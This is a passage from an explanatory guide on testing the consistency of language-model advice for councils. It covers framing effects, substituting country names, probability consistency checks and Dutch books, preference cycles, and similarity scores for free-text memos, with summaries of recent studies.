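$$p_0 + p_1 = 1$$

Here *p₀* is how often a model agrees that someone should act, and *p₁* is how often it agrees that they should not. If *p₀* + *p₁* is well below one, the model rejects both statements too often, and if it is above one, the model accepts both too often. The total was 0.46 for the small models, 0.92 for the American models and 1.16 for the Chinese models.

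Two trained readers also found much less support for the actions than the converted answers implied when they classified 198 responses by what the model had argued. Of the 102 responses that the conversion had counted as support, 39 did not support the action, and in 25 of those the model argued against it. From this sample, the researchers estimated that actual support across all the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". The sample is small, but it gives no sign that prohibiting an action made the models more likely to support it.

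The inconsistency still matters to a public body, because its software may record the decision without the reasoning. In about a third of the small models' classified responses, the reasoning contradicted the decision, compared with fewer than 5% for the commercial models. In those cases, an official who read only the reasoning would misunderstand the decision. The format may have contributed, since the models had to give their decision before their reasons. A council should test the format it will use and have someone check whether the decisions match the reasons in a sample of answers.

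Averages over many dilemmas can also conceal failures. The American models' total of 0.92 is close to one, but on the robbery dilemma their measured support rose from 40% under "should" to 98% under "should not". For this reason *Syntactic Framing Fragility* scores each dilemma separately:

$$\text{variation} = \max_f P(f) - \min_f P(f)$$

*P(f)* is the share of runs in which the model supports the action under wording *f*. If a model supports extending the student grant in 90% of runs under one wording and 30% under another, its variation is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A model that always supports the extension and one that always opposes it both score zero, so the tester doesn't need to know which policy is right.

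The measure assumes that rejecting "should not" means accepting "should", which isn't always true. An official may think that extending the grant would be acceptable but not required, and she can then reject both statements without contradicting herself. The readers found only one such response among the 198, so this can't explain much of the result. Such responses could easily be more common in policy advice, where several options are often acceptable. The tester can allow for them by adding "either would be acceptable" to the list of answers.

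The test also included longer wordings, such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". The small models' measured support for the action reached 100% here. But this sentence adds the daughter and a condition as well as a negative, and Elkins and Chun warn against attributing the result to negation alone. If a variant changes several things, the tester can't tell which of them the system got wrong.

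### The same odds in different words

Officials rarely know for certain what a policy will do, so they often describe its effects as probabilities. "A 60% chance that the pilot reduces dropouts" and "a 40% chance that it does not" give the same odds, but one draws attention to success and the other to failure. Psychologists have long known that this difference in framing affects people's choices.

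Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether framing affects models too. Their benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, appeared in October 2026 and has 240 scenarios in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, somebody with $20,000 in savings is considering investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The researchers wrote each scenario with four different probabilities, each in a gain, loss and neutral wording, for 2,880 prompts in total. Seven models answered each prompt separately with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

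Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. The recommendation flipped between yes and no in only 0.63% of comparisons, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". A tester who counted only direct reversals would therefore conclude that framing hardly matters and miss changes that can be important to an official, who may keep working on a proposal if the answer is "uncertain" but drop it if the answer is "no".

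The changes also went mostly in one direction. When the wording switched from gain to loss, the answer went from "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 comparisons and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. Together these make up 92% of all the changes. Anyone who wanted a favourable recommendation could improve their chances by describing the odds of success rather than the odds of failure.

The effect appeared in all seven models, ranging from 21.6% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest. Chance variation can't account for this. In a smaller experiment with three of the models and more conversational prompts, two runs of the same wording produced different answers 7.1% of the time, while a gain wording and a loss wording produced different answers 34.3% of the time.

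These scenarios all involve personal decisions, such as whether to start a treatment or accept a settlement, not government policy. The 32.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often a council's system would change its advice. Some of the changes may also be reasonable, because a person who mentions the chance of failure could be hinting that she is worried about it, and an adviser might take that into account. Such a change is harder to defend when the odds come from an official forecast, whose author may have chosen the wording without much thought.

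Zhang and colleagues also tested a fix. Before the model saw a prompt, they replaced the statement of the odds with a standard sentence giving both the 60% probability that the outcome will be positive and the 40% probability that it will not. Across three models and 32 scenarios reserved for this test, the share of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the models to look past the wording and use the underlying probabilities reduced it only to 22.8%.

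The standard sentence makes the two prompts identical, so the remaining disagreement is, as expected, about the same as between reruns. This repair doesn't make the model less sensitive to framing, and it depends on recognising every statement of odds and rewriting it correctly. That was easy in the experiment, where each prompt had one such statement in a known place, but a long policy paper may express risks in many ways. A council could require its staff to enter probabilities in a form that always shows both figures.

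### Changing the country or the city

Some benchmarks do cover public policy. Jensen and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, built a foreign policy benchmark with 400 scenarios about the use of force, intervention, cooperation and alliances. A program replaces "Actor A" and "Actor B" in the scenarios with pairs of real countries, such as China and Russia, Germany and France, or the United States and Mexico, which produces 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty unequal and therefore void, and the disputed area holds important natural resources. The model has to recommend either accepting the treaty or quickly moving troops into the area.

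The researchers tested seven models from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. When the models could choose only between using force and not using it, three of them recommended force to the United States and to the United Kingdom more than half the time. None of the seven did so for China, India or Russia.

This may be logically consistent, even though the researchers call it bias. They say their scenarios have no correct answers. Some scenarios suit only certain countries, so they repeated the analysis with only the scenarios that all five countries shared and got similar results. But the opponent can differ even within one scenario. In the treaty example, China faces Russia, while the United States faces Mexico. Advising more caution against Russia could be sound because it has nuclear weapons.

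The choice of options also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had two options, but when the researchers added a threat of force as a third, it mostly chose that. These answers don't contradict each other, since someone who prefers a threat must choose something else when a threat isn't offered. The council would therefore learn little from testing a system with only "extend" and "leave as is" if the system will also be able to recommend a pilot.

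Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, built a benchmark closer to a council's work. It has 170 scenarios about homelessness, each with four policies to choose from. There are 40 scenarios for each of four cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau) and ten that don't mention a city. Experts on homelessness in three of the cities ranked the policies for some of the scenarios, so the researchers could compare the models' choices with the experts'.

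The experts often disagreed. The Johannesburg and South Bend experts picked the same policy in only four of the ten scenarios that did not specify a city. GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert on six of the ten and with the Johannesburg expert on two, so how good it appeared depended on which expert the researchers compared it with. One scenario concerned an open-air drug scene in Johannesburg. The local expert chose more policing. GPT-4.1 ranked that option last and preferred a site where people could take drugs under supervision. This disagreement reflects different priorities and does not show that the model contradicted itself.

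Local context did seem to matter. Four other models agreed with the Johannesburg expert more often on scenarios about Johannesburg than on those without a city, and generally more often still when prompted to consider the local context. This is weak evidence because there was only one expert and ten scenarios of each kind, so a single different choice moves the result by ten percentage points. The benchmark also can't show what happens when only the city changes, because each city has its own scenarios. A tester could find out by copying the ten general scenarios once for each city and adding that city's name.

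Changing the place in a question should change the answer only if the new place has a different law or a fact that bears on the decision. Extending the hardship grant to students may be sensible in a district with a small college and unaffordable in one with three universities. People's names shouldn't affect a decision about eligibility. Hasan and colleagues used names from seven nationality groups in their questions and found that the models' answers varied with the names even though the logic was the same.

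To separate a place's name from the facts about it, the tester should first ask officials which facts matter. For the student question, these might be the number of students, the money available and the help that students already get. The base case then states all of them. If the tester changes only the district's name, the recommendation should stay the same. The officials should decide beforehand whether doubling the number of students, with the name unchanged, has to change the recommendation or merely may. If the tester changes the name without stating any facts, the recommendation may change or stay the same.

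Even a careful list of facts will leave something out, and the model may draw on relevant facts about a real place that aren't on the list. The tester can check for this by running the same case with an invented name, or with a letter, as in the original foreign policy scenarios. If the recommendations for "District A" and the real district differ by more than repeated runs of the same case do, the name is affecting the recommendation. An official who knows the district must then judge whether the model used a relevant fact missing from the list or only the district's reputation.

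## Testing forecasts and rankings of options

Advice to extend the student grant is usually based on a forecast, such as a 60% chance that fewer students will drop out, and a ranking that puts extending the grant above the alternatives. The council has no correct answer to compare either with, but a tester can check both against rules they must satisfy.

### Four checks on probabilities

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts with four checks. The simplest is negation: the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must sum to one. The size of a violation is

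$$|P(A) + P(\text{not } A) - 1|$$

Suppose an official asks for the probability that the student scheme will meet its target, and the system outputs 0.6. In a separate session, a colleague asks for the probability that it will miss the target, and the system again outputs 0.6. The two probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.2, so the violation is 0.2.

A system should give every paraphrase of a question the same probability, and the size of any violation is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. If three wordings get 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the violation is 0.15.

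Monotonicity applies to quantities that can move in only one direction over time. For example, the total number of students who have ever received the grant can't fall. The tester asks for forecasts for several years and calculates

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

Here *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts rise every year and −1 if they fall every year. Forecasts of 300, 500, 450 and 700 for four successive years give a *ρ* of 0.8 and a violation of 0.1. The score would be the same if the third forecast were 499, because *ρ* depends only on the order. The tester should therefore also look at how large any fall is. The number of students receiving the grant in a particular year can go down, so this check doesn't apply to it.

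Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) expanded the set to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One covers pairs like the two World Cup forecasts, where one event guarantees the other. For the student scheme, "the scheme meets its target by 2028" can't be more probable than "the scheme meets its target by 2029".

The fourth check from Fluri and colleagues uses conditional probabilities. *P(A | B)* means the probability of *A* if *B* happens, and Bayes' rule requires

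$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

because both sides equal the probability that *A* and *B* both happen. Let *A* be a fall in dropouts and *B* an extension of the grant. If the system gives the extension a probability of 0.5, and a fall in dropouts 0.6 if the extension goes ahead, the left side is 0.3. If it also gives a fall in dropouts 0.4 overall, and says there is a 0.5 chance that the council extended the grant if dropouts fall, the right side is 0.2. Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the difference, so the violation is about 0.32.

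Another of the ten checks may be more useful for policy, because officials often ask what will happen with and without a measure:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,(1 - P(B))$$

If the chance that dropouts fall is 0.6 with the extension and 0.3 without it, the overall chance must lie between 0.3 and 0.6, however likely the extension is. The 0.6 and the 0.3 don't have to sum to one, since they describe different situations. A tester who mistakes them for a negation pair will wrongly report an inconsistency.

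Forecasts can also influence the events they describe, and Fluri and colleagues warn that their checks don't allow for this. For example, a council might cancel a scheme because the system forecasts that it will fail. The tester can avoid part of this problem by asking the system what will happen if the council runs the scheme.

The 2023 scores are now dated. GPT-4 had violations above 0.2 in 10.9% of negation tests, 12.5% of paraphrase tests, 16.0% of monotonicity tests and 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule. The last figure is not comparable with the others because the Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation. A difference of just over 0.04 therefore counted as a violation above 0.2.

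### Measuring a contradiction as a sure profit

These four formulas use different scales, so their results are hard to combine. Betting provides a common scale. A forecaster who gives the scheme a 0.6 chance of meeting its target should consider 0.6 units a fair price for a bet that pays 1 unit if the scheme meets the target and nothing otherwise.

Suppose someone sells the system both that bet and a bet on the scheme missing its target, at 0.6 each. The seller collects 1.2 and has to pay out 1, because exactly one of the bets will win, so the seller is sure to gain 0.2. If the system had instead assigned each outcome a probability of 0.4, a trader could buy both bets from it for 0.8 and collect 1.

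A guaranteed profit of this kind is called arbitrage, and the set of bets that produces it is a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a finite set of forecasts is consistent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. The profit is only a measure of how badly the forecasts from the council's system conflict, so nobody needs to place any bets.

The method also works for contradictions among several forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example about share prices. A model put the chance of a modest fall at 40%, a modest rise at 38.33%, and one or the other at 81.67%, but the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one, and keep the difference.

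To find the best set of bets, Andrews and Sarkar have a computer solve

$$\max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_n| \le 1} \; \min_{\text{outcomes}} \; \sum_{i} b_i\,(x_i - p_i)$$

Here *pᵢ* is the system's probability for event *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The stake *bᵢ* is positive for a bet the trader buys and negative for one the trader sells. The computer searches for the stakes that give the largest profit in the worst possible outcome. The stakes can total at most 1, since otherwise the trader could increase the profit without limit by betting more.

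For the two forecasts of 0.6, the answer is 0.1, half the earlier profit, because the trader now stakes half a unit on each side. The result is also the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent. Here both would have to move by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues use a different type of market, in which a trader earns a logarithmic reward for correcting the system's probabilities. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.6 that the scheme will meet its target and also 0.6 that it will miss, and the trader changes both to 0.5. If the scheme meets its target, the reward is (ln 0.5 − ln 0.6) + (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4), or about 0.04. The reward is the same if the scheme misses. Paleka and colleagues treat a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

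The score is logarithmic because small differences matter more near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 for success and 0.01 for failure sum to 0.9, so their negation violation is 0.1, the same as for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. But the success forecast implies an 11% chance of failure, while the failure forecast gives a 1% chance. The logarithmic score for this pair is more than five times as high as for 0.5 and 0.6.

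The same contradiction can thus score 0.2, 0.1 or 0.04, depending on the measure. Anyone who reports or compares scores has to say which measure produced them.

### How newer models perform

In a study published in September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how likely a share's return on the next trading day was to fall within various ranges. They asked 14 related questions about each of 100 combinations of share and date, with a separate session for every question.

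The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The two forecasts of 0.6 score 0.1 on this scale, so Mistral's average contradiction was about twice as large. GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent than newer and more capable commercial models, so a council can't assume that the latest model will give the most consistent forecasts. However, all the questions were about share returns, and the ranking could differ for policy questions.

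The researchers then studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail and found that irrelevant remarks made its forecasts less consistent. Even adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" significantly increased inconsistency. One of the largest increases came when the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Officials often include remarks like these in their questions, so the test questions should include some.

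Consistency got worse when the researchers added a news headline about the company or told the model to start from how often past returns had fallen in each range. Averaging five answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical on all five runs.

Asking all 14 questions in one request almost eliminated the contradictions. A council could therefore ask for related forecasts together, for example the chances that dropouts fall, stay level and rise. It would still need to test the forecasts separately if officials will ask for them separately.

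Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet, and measured average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. Policy forecasts often cover periods that long.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

To measure accuracy, researchers wait for the outcomes and calculate a Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

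In the share-price study, more consistent models were usually more accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. However, the differences in accuracy were small, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Some models' training data may also have included the actual returns, which would distort their accuracy scores.

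Paleka and colleagues found a weaker and more variable relationship among models from 2024. They used one set of questions from forecasting websites and another that they generated from news articles. The table shows the correlation between violations on the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
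|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check requires *P(A) × P(B | A)* to equal the probability that both A and B happen. Results on this check predicted accuracy well on both sets, while results on the negation check correlated positively with accuracy on one set and negatively on the other.

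Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. The researchers compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores. The researchers also tested few forecasters and left out any that did worse than guessing.

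These results might help a council choose between models, but any particular forecast can still be consistent and wrong.

### Repairing one check at a time

Repairing one kind of contradiction can make another more common. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Negation violations above 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of tests, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If the improved consistency reflected a sound picture of the world, paraphrase violations should have fallen too.

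Paleka and colleagues built a tool that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. With GPT-4o-mini, the tool reduced violations of the checks it was adjusting for, but it did not reliably improve results on the other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

The lack of any gain in accuracy is surprising, because correcting an inconsistent set of forecasts in the right way must improve its total Brier score. In the earlier example of two forecasts of 0.6, one is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6 whatever happens, so the squared errors sum to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Moving both forecasts to 0.5 reduces the sum to 0.50. But only the total is guaranteed to improve. If the scheme meets its target, the corrected forecast of success is worse than the original, so an official who reads only that forecast may gain nothing from the correction.

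Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that some contradictions come from the way developers train models. Suppose half the writers in the training text believe a claim and half deny it. Three quarters of the believers write formally, but a quarter of the deniers do. A model that imitates this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.75 when asked formally and 0.25 when asked informally. More text of the same kind won't close the gap, because the training never compares the two answers.

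Dragonevskiy therefore trained small models with a penalty for losing money to a simulated trader. This cut the trader's guaranteed profit on negation questions roughly a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern not included in the training. But half of the first runs produced a model that gave uninformative answers. Adding a reward for well-calibrated probabilities solved this. In a larger model, some of the apparent consistency came from near-total confidence on most questions, and the training did not correct factual errors. These results come from one author's experiments on small models, and a council can't assume that a commercial provider has done anything similar.

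A tester should keep some checks back when trying to improve a system. If the developers have seen only the negation and paraphrase tests, the tester can use the conditional tests to check whether the improvement extends beyond those two types.

### Cycles in rankings

When a system compares options two at a time, its choices should fit a single ranking. If it chooses extending the student grant over running a pilot, and running a pilot over leaving the scheme unchanged, it should also choose extending the grant over leaving the scheme unchanged. This property is called transitivity. If the system instead chooses leaving the scheme unchanged over extending the grant, its choices form a cycle and no ranking fits them.

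When the preferences form a cycle, the order of the comparisons determines the recommendation, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. Suppose the council first compares extending the grant with running a pilot, then compares the winner with leaving the scheme alone. Extending the grant wins the first comparison but loses the second, so the system recommends no change. If the council instead starts by comparing the pilot with no change, the pilot wins but then loses to extending the grant, so the system recommends the extension.

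A tester has to know how often cycles would appear by chance. Three comparisons with two possible answers each give eight patterns, and two of those are cycles, so a system that flipped a coin each time would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases. It would also avoid one in 75% of cases, which could look like a respectable score. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, adjust their consistency scores for chance with a formula that works here too:

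$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

With three options, coin flips avoid cycles 75% of the time, so a system that avoids them in 90% of cases scores (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.6. With four options, coin flips avoid cycles only 37.5% of the time, so results for different numbers of options need different baselines.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of how people and models judge long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Its test left out sets of choices that could not reveal a cycle, so the chance rate for the remaining sets is higher than a quarter.

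Cycles can have different causes. A system may have one ranking and occasionally make a mistake, or it may switch between several rankings. Suppose it uses these three equally often:

- extend, pilot, leave as is
- pilot, leave as is, extend
- leave as is, extend, pilot

Each of the three rankings is consistent, but extending beats the pilot in two of them, the pilot beats leaving the scheme in two, and leaving the scheme beats extending in two. The averaged choices therefore form a cycle, as majority votes can even when each voter's ranking is consistent. The French philosopher Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

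*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such mixtures in seven models that anyone can download. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Random errors around a single ranking could not explain the contradictions, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. The researchers suggest that models absorb the conflicting values of many authors. That can't be the full explanation, because several rankings were also needed to explain some models' choices about half-lives, where only one ranking is correct.

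A council could check whether its system switches rankings by asking it to rank all the options many times, in separate sessions. If the same few rankings keep recurring, the system may be shifting between priorities such as cost and fairness, and officials can try stating which one matters more.

### Rankings of moral values

Many policy choices involve competing values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models rank such values consistently. They used seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. A model read short descriptions of two wrongs and chose the worse one. The researchers tested all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models.

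In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Random preferences among seven items would do so in only about one set in 400. But the model's preferences were often weak. Only eight sets still passed when the model had to choose in line with the ranking at least 90% of the time, and GPT-5.2 produced six of those.

The rankings also depended on which description came first. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the contradictions in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

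Averaging all 12 sets for each model hid these problems. Four of the five models then appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Testers should therefore check each set for cycles before averaging, and compare the two orders separately.

Wasson and colleagues also found that a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices in only 13 of the 60 sets. This seems to conflict with the findings of Chawla and colleagues, but Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for random choices and asked which explanation predicted better. It's still too early to treat mixtures as the standard explanation for cycles.

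All five models answered without reasoning first, because the researchers needed the probabilities of the first token. A system that reasons before answering might do better or worse. The descriptions differed somewhat in severity within each level, so the study is better evidence about consistency than about which values the models prioritized.

### Adding an option

A system can rank pairs of options consistently and still reverse one of those rankings when another option is added. Suppose it recommends extending the student grant over leaving the scheme unchanged. When the tester adds a pilot to the list, the system recommends leaving the scheme unchanged. This violates what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option should not change the order of the existing ones.

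Switching to the pilot would not break the rule, because a system may rank the new option first. Gemini 1.5 Pro often did so when the foreign policy benchmark added a threat of force to the options.

Since a system's answers vary between runs, one reversal proves little. The tester can run both lists many times and compare how often the system picks each of the original options. A new option may take choices away from them, but it shouldn't make the system pick either of them more often. For example, a system fails this test if it recommends leaving the scheme alone in 30% of runs with two options and in 55% when the pilot is added as a third. A fixed mixture of consistent rankings can't produce this increase, because adding an option never moves an existing one up any ranking.

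Such a change can be reasonable if the new option carries information. If the tester adds "extend the grant and close the youth centre to pay for it", the system may infer that the council has no spare money, which makes extending the grant look riskier and leaving the scheme alone look better. Even adding a pilot may suggest that the evidence is weak or that the council can wait.

The tester can avoid this problem by putting that information in both versions. If the base case already states that the budget is fully committed and that a decision can wait a year, an added option gives the system no new information about either. The tester can also add an option that is plainly worse than an existing one, such as extending the grant with an application form twice as long. If the system then favors the ordinary extension more often, it is probably responding to the comparison with the worse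 option. The tester should vary the new option's position on the list to separate its effect from that of order.

### Consistency without commitment

Paleka and colleagues note that a system can pass three of their ten consistency checks by answering 50% to every question. It passes the negation check because its probabilities for an event happening and not happening sum to one, and the paraphrase check because its answers never change with the wording. It fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first, to equal the probability of both. The system gives 0.5 for both events happening, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

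Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, a workshop paper from June 2026, studied this problem in logic questions. They gave small models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them, then asked separately whether its opposite followed. They added the two probabilities of a "yes" to get a commitment score, *c*, and counted a contradiction only when the total exceeded one:

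$$c = P(\text{yes to } A) + P(\text{yes to not } A), \qquad \text{violation} = \max(0,\; c - 1)$$

A total below one isn't necessarily a mistake here, because the premises may not settle the question. But a model that answers "no" to everything will never have a violation, so the researchers also measured how often each model gave a definite answer, defined as giving one answer a probability of at least 0.6 and at least 0.1 more than the other.

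| Model | Average violation | Committed | Correct when committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.025 | 7.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.6% |

Qwen2.5-3B had by far the fewest contradictions, but it gave a definite answer to only about 15 of the 204 questions. It avoided a definite answer just as often when the premises settled the question as when they didn't, so this wasn't sensible caution. TinyLlama tended to answer "yes" to both questions and contradicted itself every time. These models are tiny by current standards, and their results are a poor guide to how a system a council might buy would perform, but the same weakness in the scoring would affect a test of any model.

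For forecasts, a tester should use the two-sided negation check, because a scheme must either meet its target or miss it, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.1 for each would pass Mohammad and Hasan's one-sided check but have a violation of 0.8 under Fluri and colleagues' formula. A system that always answers 50% would pass the two-sided check, so the tester can include questions whose forecasts should clearly differ, such as the chances of enrolling 10 students and 10,000. Similarly, a system can produce consistent rankings by rating every option equally good. The tester should therefore report how often the system gives a definite answer alongside its consistency score, and separate the cases where the evidence supports a definite answer from those where it doesn't.

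## Testing recommendations written as free text

Officials who ask for policy advice usually want a memo, not a choice from a list. Memos are harder to compare than fixed answers because similar wording can carry opposite advice. Consider three recommendations on the student grant:

- **Version A:** "The council should extend the grant to students this year because dropouts are rising."
- **Version B:** "The council should not extend the grant to students this year, although dropouts are rising."
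- **Version C:** "With more students leaving their courses, the scheme ought to cover them from now on."

Memos A and B contradict each other even though they share almost every word, while A and C give the same advice in mostly different words. A tester needs a method that matches A with C and separates both from B. The options are to calculate a similarity score, check whether each memo implies the other, extract the recommended actions, or have another model or an expert read the memos.

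### Similarity scores

The oldest scores count the words that two texts share, so they would rate A as closer to B than to C. Newer ones use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with related content get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match:

$$\frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\|v_1\|\,\|v_2\|}$$

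Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors representing two texts point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. Scoring thousands of pairs takes little computation. But the score reflects everything in the text, and the recommendation may be one sentence in a three-page memo.

A wrong answer can therefore get a high similarity score. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 models questions about Chinese and English policy documents. The researchers measured how similar each answer was to a reference answer and had another model judge whether it was correct. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity, 0.71, and the lowest accuracy, 40%. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate at 77%, with a similarity of only 0.65. The researchers attribute this to some models repeating the policy's clauses without answering the question.

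Similarity scores can also miss a change in one important detail. Lee (2026), in *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 20 exercise plans for each of six invented people. Plans for the same person had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.94. Yet for a healthy 30-year-old man who wanted to build muscle, 14 plans prescribed moderate resistance training and six prescribed high-intensity training. Two memos on the student grant could likewise differ only in how much each student should receive.

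### The crisis simulation of 2024

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used a similarity score to measure how much a model's advice varied between runs. The models read a briefing about a fictitious crisis in the Taiwan Strait, in which Chinese vessels were manoeuvring dangerously close to American warships. Each model then recommended a course of action to the American president in its own words. The researchers chose this setting because the American military had reportedly tested language models in similar exercises.

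The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all of which are now old. They ran 20 simulations per model. In each simulation, the model answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, which produced 190 pairs of responses.

To compare two responses, they used BERTScore. It gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, finds the most similar token in the other text, and combines these matches into one score. Their measure of inconsistency was

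$$\text{inconsistency} = \text{average of } (1 - \text{BERTScore}) \text{ over all pairs}$$

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1. To interpret the values in between, the researchers had GPT-4o mini make controlled changes in answers to general-knowledge questions.

| Change to the text | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.08 |
| Restructured sentences | 0.17 |
| Changed meaning, with the wording kept as close as possible | 0.37 |

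They took 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. All five models were far more inconsistent than synonyms or restructuring would explain. GPT-4 was the most inconsistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the least.

One pair of responses from GPT-4 scored 0.73. Both recommended going to the United Nations. One also advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more military personnel for now. The other advised spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defence systems and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. An official would act differently on each, but they don't contradict each other on every point, and we can't tell from the score where they differ.

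The researchers then asked how the president should respond to a specific incident, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Inconsistency fell, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable responses. Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference for most models. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 made the OpenAI models more consistent, but their inconsistency scores remained higher than the researchers would expect for texts with the same meaning.

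They also tested whether prompt wording mattered, using the four OpenAI models at temperature zero. The paper's abstract reports that equivalent wordings can cause more variation than random sampling, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. Across 20 prompts with the same meaning, responses varied about as much as responses to one prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and significantly less than at a temperature of 1. For GPT-4, rewording caused less variation than even a temperature of 0.2 did.

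Larger changes had larger effects. When the researchers changed the conflict, the country or the model's role, most models' answers varied about as much as they did at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers varied more than they did on a single prompt at a temperature of 1. The researchers expected the same decision in all these versions but acknowledge that the information a model has about a different conflict may affect its advice.

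The 0.25 threshold may also be unreliable for memos written separately, because these differ in vocabulary, order and detail all at once, while the calibration texts changed in only one way at a time. Two such memos could easily score above 0.25 and still recommend the same thing, and a direct reversal that otherwise keeps the original wording might score lower than they do. Anyone using such a score should first calculate it for pairs of memos that officials have already judged to give the same or opposite advice. If the scores for the two groups overlap much, no threshold will separate them.

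No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) builds on it with repeated runs and framing sentences added to otherwise identical scenarios. However, it shuffles the order of the answers, so it appears to test choices from a list rather than free text.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Extend the grant to all students" entails "extend the grant to part-time students", but the second does not entail the first. If each text entails the other, they have the same meaning. Programs that check entailment label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, so they can detect that versions A and B conflict.

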